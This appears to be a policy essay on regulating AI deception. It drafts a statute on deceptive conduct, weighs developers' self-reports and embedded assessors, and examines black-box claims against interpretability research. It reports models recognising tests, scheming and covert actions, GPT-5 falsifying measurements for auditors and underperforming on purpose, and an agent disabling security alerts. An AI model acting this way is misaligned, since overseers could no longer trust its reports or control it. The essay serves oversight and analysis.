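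### Can a law call a missing method into being?

Supporters of demanding laws argue that companies develop safety methods when they have to. Their best precedent is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut two kinds of exhaust pollution by 90% by 1975. The industry protested that it lacked the technology. Regulators granted extra time, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. Similarly, in 1962 Congress required drug manufacturers to show in well-controlled studies that their medicines worked, and controlled trials became routine.

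In both cases, the method of measurement existed before the law. Engineers could measure exhaust emissions before they could clean them, and researchers had been running randomised drug trials since the 1940s. The laws forced companies to improve their products or to use a known test more widely. A law that demanded proof of an AI model's honest intentions would require companies to improve their models and would also depend on a test that does not yet exist.

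Lie detectors for people are a closer parallel. American security agencies have wanted a reliable one for most of a century and have screened staff with the polygraph for decades. In a 2003 review of the evidence, the US National Research Council calculated that if ten of 10,000 employees were spies, a polygraph set to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Strong demand and steady funding had kept the test in use but had not made it accurate enough for screening.

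Critics also warn of paper compliance, in which companies produce the required documents without becoming safer. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits of them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot tell which, because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

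Regulators can fall into the same habit. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how American courts and legislators, unable to judge technical decisions, increasingly checked whether agencies had followed procedure. It recently took the government three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number, the limit for fine particles in the air. Caputo hopes that AI tools could help overseers examine agencies' reasoning itself, but calls this part of his argument speculative.

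A good test can also fail if the product detects it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the fraud by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven on the road. AI models that recognise evaluations are a close parallel, although a model may learn this behaviour without anyone intending it.

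The precedents suggest that legislators should require specific results where these can be measured, and otherwise require that a measurement be developed. For example, a law could require companies to report how often their monitors miss planted misbehaviour, lower the permitted rate as monitors improve, and fund research into what they miss. It would also need consequences for companies that fall short. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

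### Redrafting "no deceptive intent"

Suppose a bill says, "Before releasing a model, the developer shall prove that it has no deceptive intent." No current method can provide that proof, including the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested. An honest company could not sign a statement that it had complied, but a careless one would sign and attach some test results.

The FRONTIER Act suggests a better starting point because it also treats deception as an event. A developer would have to report within 72 hours if a model used deceptive techniques to subvert its controls or monitoring in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke it. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident, including this one, require no harm. But the bill doesn't define "deceptive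 techniques", and a company could argue that a given case had not raised the risk enough to count.

A clause that developers could meet now might read:

1. "Deceptive conduct" means that a model, while carrying out a task, (a) reports something that the records of the task contradict, (b) omits an action or obstacle that its instructions required it to report, or (c) disables, evades or alters a safeguard or log without permission.
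2. Before release, an independent tester shall run the model on at least 10,000 tasks, chosen at random from records of recent use and not disclosed to the developer.
3. The tester shall report every run of the test, the cases of deceptive conduct found, and the share of planted cases that its grading system caught. The highest failure rate consistent with these results, at 95% confidence, must not exceed 0.1%.
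4. The tester shall report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and give the results for those tasks separately.
5. After release, the developer shall monitor the model's work and report any case under 1(c) to the regulator within 72 hours. Every three months, an outside body shall measure how often the monitors miss planted cases and how often they raise false alarms.
6. The developer shall not present these results as proof that the model has no deceptive intent.

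The first item replaces a state of mind with conduct that a person can check against a log. OpenAI has reported all three kinds of conduct in its own models. The definition will also cover some honest mistakes. A regulator might accept this, because a false report can harm a user whatever caused it.

The tester cannot read 10,000 transcripts closely, so an AI grader would flag suspicious ones for people to check. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest tasks, people would have about 100 extra transcripts to read. The grader will also miss some cases, and the third item corrects for this. Before that correction, four confirmed cases in 10,000 tasks give a highest plausible failure rate of 0.092%, based on standard statistical tables, and the model passes. But if the grader caught only 80% of the planted cases, the tester divides 0.092% by 0.8 to get 0.114%, and the model fails. With three confirmed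 cases, the corrected figure is 0.097%, and the model passes. A developer would therefore want the tester to use a grader that misses few cases.

The 0.1% limit is an illustration, and legislators would have to choose a figure for each use. In a service that handles a million tasks a day, a 0.1% limit would allow up to 1,000 deceptive ones, which may be tolerable for drafting emails but not for transferring money.

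The redraft no longer makes the original promise. A model with a hidden aim could still pass by behaving well whenever it suspected a test, and the fourth item would expose only some of these cases. If the model showed signs of recognizing the test in half the tasks, the regulator could learn little from the failure rate about its behavior in ordinary use. The regulator could then allow release only where a person approves each payment, deletion or other action that is hard to reverse.

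## How far can policymakers rely on developers' own accounts of progress?

Policymakers can usually rely on developers' detailed reports of what went wrong with their models, but they should check claims of progress before acting on them. A regulator enforcing a clause on deceptive conduct needs figures, and most of those figures come from the companies it regulates. A company can mislead without inventing anything, because it chooses what to measure, which results to publish and how much outsiders can see.

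### Why most of the evidence comes from companies

Developers hold the most capable models, their training data and the logs of what the models do at work, and they employ many of the researchers who understand these models. For example, only OpenAI has the logs needed to count how often its monitors flag its staff's coding agents. Outside testers usually send a model questions from their own computers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this reveals little about how the model interacts with the company's own monitors and security controls, which failed in several recent incidents.

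Some tests are also too demanding for most outsiders to run. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to estimate how much harm a malicious user could do with them. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says few other organisations have the equipment and skills to do this. It therefore asked outsiders to review its methods, and gave reasons when it rejected their recommendations.

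A system card is the most useful company document for comparing models, because a developer repeats many of the same tests from one model to the next. Readers could learn from GPT-6 Astra's card, for instance, that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessors'. But the company also decides how much of an outside tester's work to include. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

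Research posts explain a single finding in more depth, and companies often use them to describe failures. In one case, an agent turned off security alerts. According to OpenAI, the user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover the alerts too. This explanation is plausible and fairly reassuring, but an outsider would need the agent's records to confirm it.

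Executives' essays are good evidence of what a company has promised but weak evidence about methods. In testimony, legislators can ask follow-up questions, and a witness who knowingly lies to Congress may be committing a crime. These safeguards help little if nobody questions a doubtful statement, as happened with Casado's claim that the black-box problem had been solved.

### A claim that grew in the retelling

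OpenAI announced a thirtyfold fall in covert actions after anti-scheming training, but said that the improvement was smaller in realistic conversations and that the models' awareness of being tested may have affected the results. The company had trained the models itself and developed tests for the study with Apollo.

The Decoder's news report *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* kept the caveat about test awareness and added others from the research paper. Models sometimes cited the anti-scheming rules correctly while breaking them. When the researchers trained a model further for performance alone, some of the deception came back.

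The claim is considerably different in Longterm Wiki's *Apollo Research*, a reference page about the organisation. The page says the work cut "detected scheming" thirtyfold and provided "the first systematic empirical evidence for deceptive alignment". But the researchers had counted covert actions, which do not require a secret agenda. According to The Decoder, they did so because o3 and o4-mini were not yet capable of full-blown schemes. A fall in covert actions also cannot be the first evidence that scheming exists, and the page itself describes an Apollo study from December 2024 that reported scheming in six models.

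An official who copied the wiki's sentence into a briefing would tell a minister that developers had nearly eliminated scheming, which OpenAI did not claim. Anyone citing a developer's figure should go back to the original document and report what the researchers counted, which models they tested and the main caveat.

Accurate summaries of the same results can leave very different impressions. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3. It also reports that GPT-5 gave auditors falsified measurements, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and underperformed on tests to avoid losing its abilities. From these results, a company could truthfully announce an improvement and a critic could say that the model lies to auditors. To choose between these accounts, a regulator would need to know how often the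 model behaves this way and decide what rate is tolerable.

### When a developer reports bad news

OpenAI published an unfavourable result in the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a test that asks for publicly available facts about people, o3 made up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1. It also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said it needed more research to understand why.

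OpenAI chose and ran this test itself, and could have made o3 look better by reporting only accuracy. It also had results from SimpleQA, another factual test, on which the difference between the models looked minor. The company gained nothing obvious by publishing the worse result, since inventing facts about people doesn't help sell a chatbot, and this makes the result more credible. Admissions of danger are harder to judge, because a company that warns that its model is a highly capable hacker is also advertising the model's abilities.

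A company can also influence how readers interpret problems that outsiders found. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. OpenAI wrote that some such tests deliberately use lowered safeguards and do not show how models ordinarily behave in public products. This context is relevant, but it meant that readers got the company's interpretation along with the news.

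Information that a company never publishes is the hardest to assess. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting tests, includes an item on whether the developer ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model without reporting it. Medicine has faced the same problem. American law requires companies to register many drug trials publicly, so outsiders can notice when results are missing. AI developers could do something similar without revealing their test questions by publishing a cryptographic hash of their sealed test plans (a short code computed from the file). When a developer later released its plan, anyone could confirm that it had not changed.

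### How outsiders score disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its collaborators, is one of several attempts to measure how open developers are. Each company gets one point for every item it discloses from a list of 100. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned a point for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can refuse it, but no point for its main public datasets, which it did not disclose.

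The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies, so the fall does not show that every company became more secretive. Companies earn points for disclosing facts whether or not those facts are reassuring, and naming a web crawler can earn as much as a disclosure about safety testing.

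The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers safety more directly. Outside experts grade companies on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so the grades depend on the experts' judgement and partly on what companies say about themselves. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades around D. The institute campaigns against developing superintelligence, so companies may dispute its choice of criteria.

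*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' policies for managing severe risks. On sharing test results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest-scoring company 0%. These scores are for promises, which a high-scoring company could still break.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used AI to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, giving safety topics the most weight. The models lost the most points on deception, hallucination and child safety. xAI was among the leaders, at about 80%, but it tied for last in the Stanford index the same month. An analyst who cites a transparency ranking should therefore explain what it counts.

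### Promises that change without notice

Scores also go out of date when companies rewrite their policies. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each important change, Zhu asked whether a reader of the company's own explanation would learn about it:

strict silent rate = (unmentioned changes + vaguely mentioned changes) / all important changes

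Companies left 30% of the changes out of their explanations entirely and mentioned another 34% too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed, which gives a strict silent rate of 64%. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment, where the strict silent rate was 70%, than about strengthening one, where it was 52%.

Some weakening may be sensible, for instance when a company drops a test that no longer works. The coding also needs to be repeated independently, because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first pass, Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 decisions, and no other person coded the documents independently. Even so, Zhu's proposed remedy would be easy to adopt. California requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but not a list of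 the changes. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its main safety policy that show every edit, and legislators could require other companies to do the same.

### Putting outsiders inside the company

Embedded assessors offer a more direct check. They are independent evaluators who work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues compare them to the inspectors who work on site at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Those inspectors have legal powers, but AI companies have so far admitted assessors by agreement.

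In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

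The investigation of the Hugging Face attack that summer was also limited. The investigators had six days on site and, according to Charnock and colleagues, could not question the model involved. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even with access, investigators need enough people and time to study the material.

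On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded assessors the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for assessors that gave the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the idea "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

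### The terms OpenAI agreed

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. The table combines that announcement with the terms the assessors published.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
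| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; a broader review of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training, to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

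Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

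*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit Transluce, sets out the pilot's terms. From early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can also read raw chains of thought, selected tests and safety case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff. It pays for computing but not for their work. Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted copy.

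If an OpenAI employee tells an Apollo researcher that a team switched off a monitor during training, Apollo cannot publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI attests to it, meaning formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

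These terms are still better than those of a year earlier. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that outside testers needed its written approval before publishing their work, and that the company treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now tell the public when restrictions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not fully do after the summer review. But the new terms keep part of the old arrangement by barring Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to test.

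### Do the terms meet the pledge?

The terms do not yet give assessors employee-like access. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, writes that its access is "not comparable" to that level. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the assessments because credible groups will examine useful questions, and nobody forced OpenAI to let them.

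Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also accuse the company of retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he asked colleagues why they were negotiating with auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. The three know the company from inside, but they may hold a grudge. OpenAI had accused them of improperly sharing information while working with outside researchers, so other employees may hesitate to speak to assessors even if the terms allow it. Mother Jones, one of the harshest critics, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

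OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. AI companies also worry that assessors could take secrets to rivals. This concern justifies supervised computers, restrictions on what assessors may take home and waiting periods before they join a competitor, but it does not explain why the assessments are so short. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months, and want companies to give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request.

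### Independence, and how to weigh what developers publish

Better access might not make assessors more critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff become reluctant to criticise them. He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. These concerns conflict because the conversations that help auditors understand a company also lead to friendships with its staff. Rotating assessors and paying them from a fund the company doesn't control could reduce the problem.

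Commercial ties are another concern. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may still make models safer, but a regulator should treat it as technical help to OpenAI, not as an independent audit.

Models may respond differently to an assessor than to an ordinary user. Krywko reports that Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at AI companies. An assessor working on OpenAI's computers could appear to be one of these users.

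A writer in the Financial Express asks readers to imagine a drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators and decides which findings to publish. The comparison with AI developers is fair, although drug companies do fund trials and choose investigators. Regulators can still use the results because they see the detailed data and can refuse to approve the drug. No AI regulator has comparable powers over a new chatbot, so assessors have to do more of the work of checking developers' claims.

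Two other checks require less trust in the developer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both had the skills to do this well and no reason to flatter a competitor, but rivals may go easy on each other if they expect to be tested in return. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. Both sides approved the code, then loaded the encrypted test questions and the model's weights. Only the evaluators could decrypt and grade the answers. Google could not train the model on the questions, and the evaluators could not copy the weights. The enclave protects the integrity of the test, but the model might still behave differently in use.

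A policymaker can give considerable weight to a company's specific, unflattering result when the company explains how it got the result. A claim of progress deserves less weight if the company chose the measure, ran the test and has let nobody repeat it. The claim may still be true, and a regulator can ask for the data behind it. If the claim will support a licence, an outside group should test it on a sample the company did not select.

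When the embedded assessors publish their reports, regulators should look first at what the assessors asked for and did not receive. Transluce has promised to list which access OpenAI approved and which it declined. If the list includes a test result that OpenAI refused to share, a regulator with the power to demand documents can ask for it.

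## When does calling AI an unknowable black box understate what is known?

When a regulator asks a developer why its model did something, the developer may reply that nobody understands how large models work. It is true that nobody can give a complete account of one, but the reply understates the evidence if it implies that nobody can ever explain, predict or control anything a model does. A committee of British MPs came close to making that stronger claim in May 2024, months after Andreessen Horowitz had told the House of Lords that the black-box problem was solved.

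### From "currently cannot" to "will remain"

The MPs' claim appears in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). They wrote in their summary that the basis of a black-box system's recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". In their headline advice, they omit the "may" and ask readers to accept that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable", and to focus on checking the outputs instead.

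The sources the MPs cited were more cautious. An expert group had written, in a paper for the AI summit in Seoul, that researchers "currently cannot" explain in terms people can understand how general-purpose models reach their outputs. The Lords committee had called language models poorly understood. Both statements describe the present, and the MPs themselves added the prediction about future models. Their only stated reason was that current models are complex and future ones probably will be too.

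Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, sounds just as alarmed in *The urgency of interpretability* but makes a different claim. He wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Reece, 2025). He thinks, though, that researchers may eventually build something like an MRI scanner for AI models, and Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models* reports that he wants Anthropic to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The auditing games of 2026 suggest that this goal will be hard to reach.

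Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. They don't explain how they arrived at this range, which spans a factor of 100. Still, they are guessing how far the field has to go, not claiming that it can never get there. If the field's understanding doubled every two years, it would get there in about 11 years starting from 1/50, or 25 years starting from 1/5,000. Nobody can measure understanding that precisely, so this calculation only illustrates that a distant goal may still be reachable.

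Some people who know the field well suspect that neural networks will always be partly opaque. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has said that much of what is inside them may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball quotes Olah and recalls writing in 2024 that networks may never be perfectly explainable. Both men said "may", and their statements concern only complete explanations.

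### Four statements that sound alike

Debate about black boxes conflates four claims: people do not fully understand AI models now, nobody could ever understand them, nobody can predict what they will do, and nobody can control them. The evidence for the first claim is overwhelming, but it does not establish any of the others.

At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked his audience which experts fully understand modern AI models. The answer on his slide was that no one does, because "AIs are black boxes". In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes giving a talk the same day that disputed this label. Henry agrees that nobody fully understands the models, but objects that "black box" suggests nobody can look inside, when anyone who has the weights can. Henry compares the models to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the wiring diagram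 of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

People lack an understanding of AI models at a useful level. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The gears obey the laws of physics, but a lecture on quantum fields would not help someone who wants to know how they fit together. Similarly, researchers can calculate everything a model does without being able to describe the parts that matter.

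**A model that is not fully understood may still be understandable.** In 2023, while working at OpenAI, Nick Cammarata tried to interpret the 307,200 neurons, or units, of an early language model named GPT-2 XL and succeeded with 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported in October 2026 that he had returned to the same model with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The two percentages use different standards, so they don't show a fortyfold gain, but at least some of the neurons that looked unintelligible in 2023 can be interpreted.

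**A process can be predictable without being fully understood.** The philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term "epistemic opacity" for a process whose steps the responsible person cannot follow in the time available. Schliesser (2026) explains in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* that physicists use some simulations that are opaque in this way. For example, a program may estimate how much radiation gets through a shield by following millions of simulated particles through random collisions. Nobody could check every path, but physicists can rely on the result if similar simulations have matched their measurements.

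A language model's failures can be predictable even to someone who doesn't know what causes them. Based on OpenAI's own test of o3, someone who asked the model 1,000 similar questions about people could expect roughly 330 invented answers. This forecast has the same limits as any other test result.

**People can control a system without fully understanding it.** As Ball points out, people ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. In 1788, decades before the theory, James Watt fitted his engines with a governor that kept their speed steady. Transluce's researchers corrected a Llama model's mistake in comparing 9.11 and 9.9 without understanding the rest of the model. But controlling a capable agent is much harder than correcting one known fault, and the Hugging Face attack showed that developers can fail to do it.

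### The dispute among interpretability researchers

Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make neurons useless as a guide to what a model is doing. A famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, argues that researchers misread such cases. He thinks this neuron detects V shapes.

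Cammarata also estimates, from a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations count as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so gains if people believe models are readable.

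His colleagues published firmer evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied another Qwen model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations, its training loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Using only the description, another AI model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description such as "mentions the Titanic" rules out nearly all of it. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.

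These results make it hard to claim that nobody can know anything about a model's internal workings, but they are far from a complete account. A rare behaviour that depends on the weak activations may not show up in the average loss, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

According to the Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised the more basic objection that even if researchers could say what each neuron does, a neuron that detects pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one that represents socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Nanda also thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

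The most enthusiastic reactions came from people outside interpretability research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, and a post noting that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, considered it merely fine. Mowshowitz calls it good work but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Similarly, many of the people who declared the black box open in 2023 did not study interpretability.

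Partial insight into a model can also mislead. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to state how uncertain each explanation is and test it against rival ones. A regulator who receives an explanation of a model could ask whether the same tool produces an equally convincing one for an untrained copy.

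Interpretability tools may also fall behind the models. Amodei warned in 2025 that capabilities were advancing faster than interpretability, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that each new generation of models is usually much more complex. Cammarata expects the tools to keep up, because larger models have more specialised neurons and each neuron that researchers understand helps them work out its neighbours. He calls his most optimistic conclusions highly speculative. Nobody outside the AI companies can check whether his methods work on their closed models, a limit that testingthewaters (2026) regrets in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

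*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards solving particular safety problems. The team judges that full understanding is not a good near-term aim, but it also assumes that partial understanding is worth having.

### What goes wrong when policy confuses them

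The headline advice of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee could lead a regulator to rely on output testing alone. Testing outputs is sensible because, as the committee's chair, Greg Clark, warned, biases may not be detectable in the way a model is constructed. The auditing games support this, since the best-performing tools did not read activations. But output tests alone may not tell the two bookkeeping agents apart. The body of the committee's report also asked regulators to try to establish how models arrive at their outputs, but the headline advice leaves this out.

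Opacity alone is also a weak reason to ban an AI system, because it is a poor guide to danger. A network that sorts a museum's photographs may be as hard to read as one that operates the valves in a chemical plant, and a model that everyone understood completely could still give good instructions for making nerve gas. If legislators banned a dangerous model only for being opaque, its developer could demand repeal as soon as interpretability improved. In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute used the more relevant test of whether people could build it safely and controllably.

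Opacity is a good objection in some narrower cases. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans or parole, should use models that people can read, because such models often predict as well as opaque ones on the kind of data involved. Banning opaque models for these decisions gives up little if a readable model works as well.

A minister who thinks models are unknowable has no reason to fund research into how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares see the weakness of interpretability research as a reason to fund it. They say they once urged a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way. They guess that, in early 2025, the field had about 0.1% as many people as research on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. If so, it had about a tenth as much funding per person.

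The same belief can discourage lawmakers from requiring access to weights. Goodfire's researchers could examine the Qwen models because anyone can download them. If a law gives auditors of closed models only chat access because lawmakers assume nothing can be learned from the weights, the auditors will be unable to test that assumption.

Finally, a developer or public agency may use opacity as an excuse to explain nothing, even though much of what a court or citizen needs does not depend on interpretability. Caputo distinguishes between understanding the reasons for a government decision and identifying who is responsible for it. He proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He also proposes that a significant change of model should trigger new procedural steps. He thinks agencies could adopt this with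 existing technology.

Suppose a benefits office replaces its model with a newer version, and a claimant loses her payments the following week. The office may be unable to say which activations led to the refusal. It can still say who approved the new version, how often it wrongly refused claims in testing, and whether the decision changes when staff correct her recorded income and run the claim again. The MPs wanted people affected by algorithmic decisions to have a right to challenge them before a trained human reviewer, who would need these facts.
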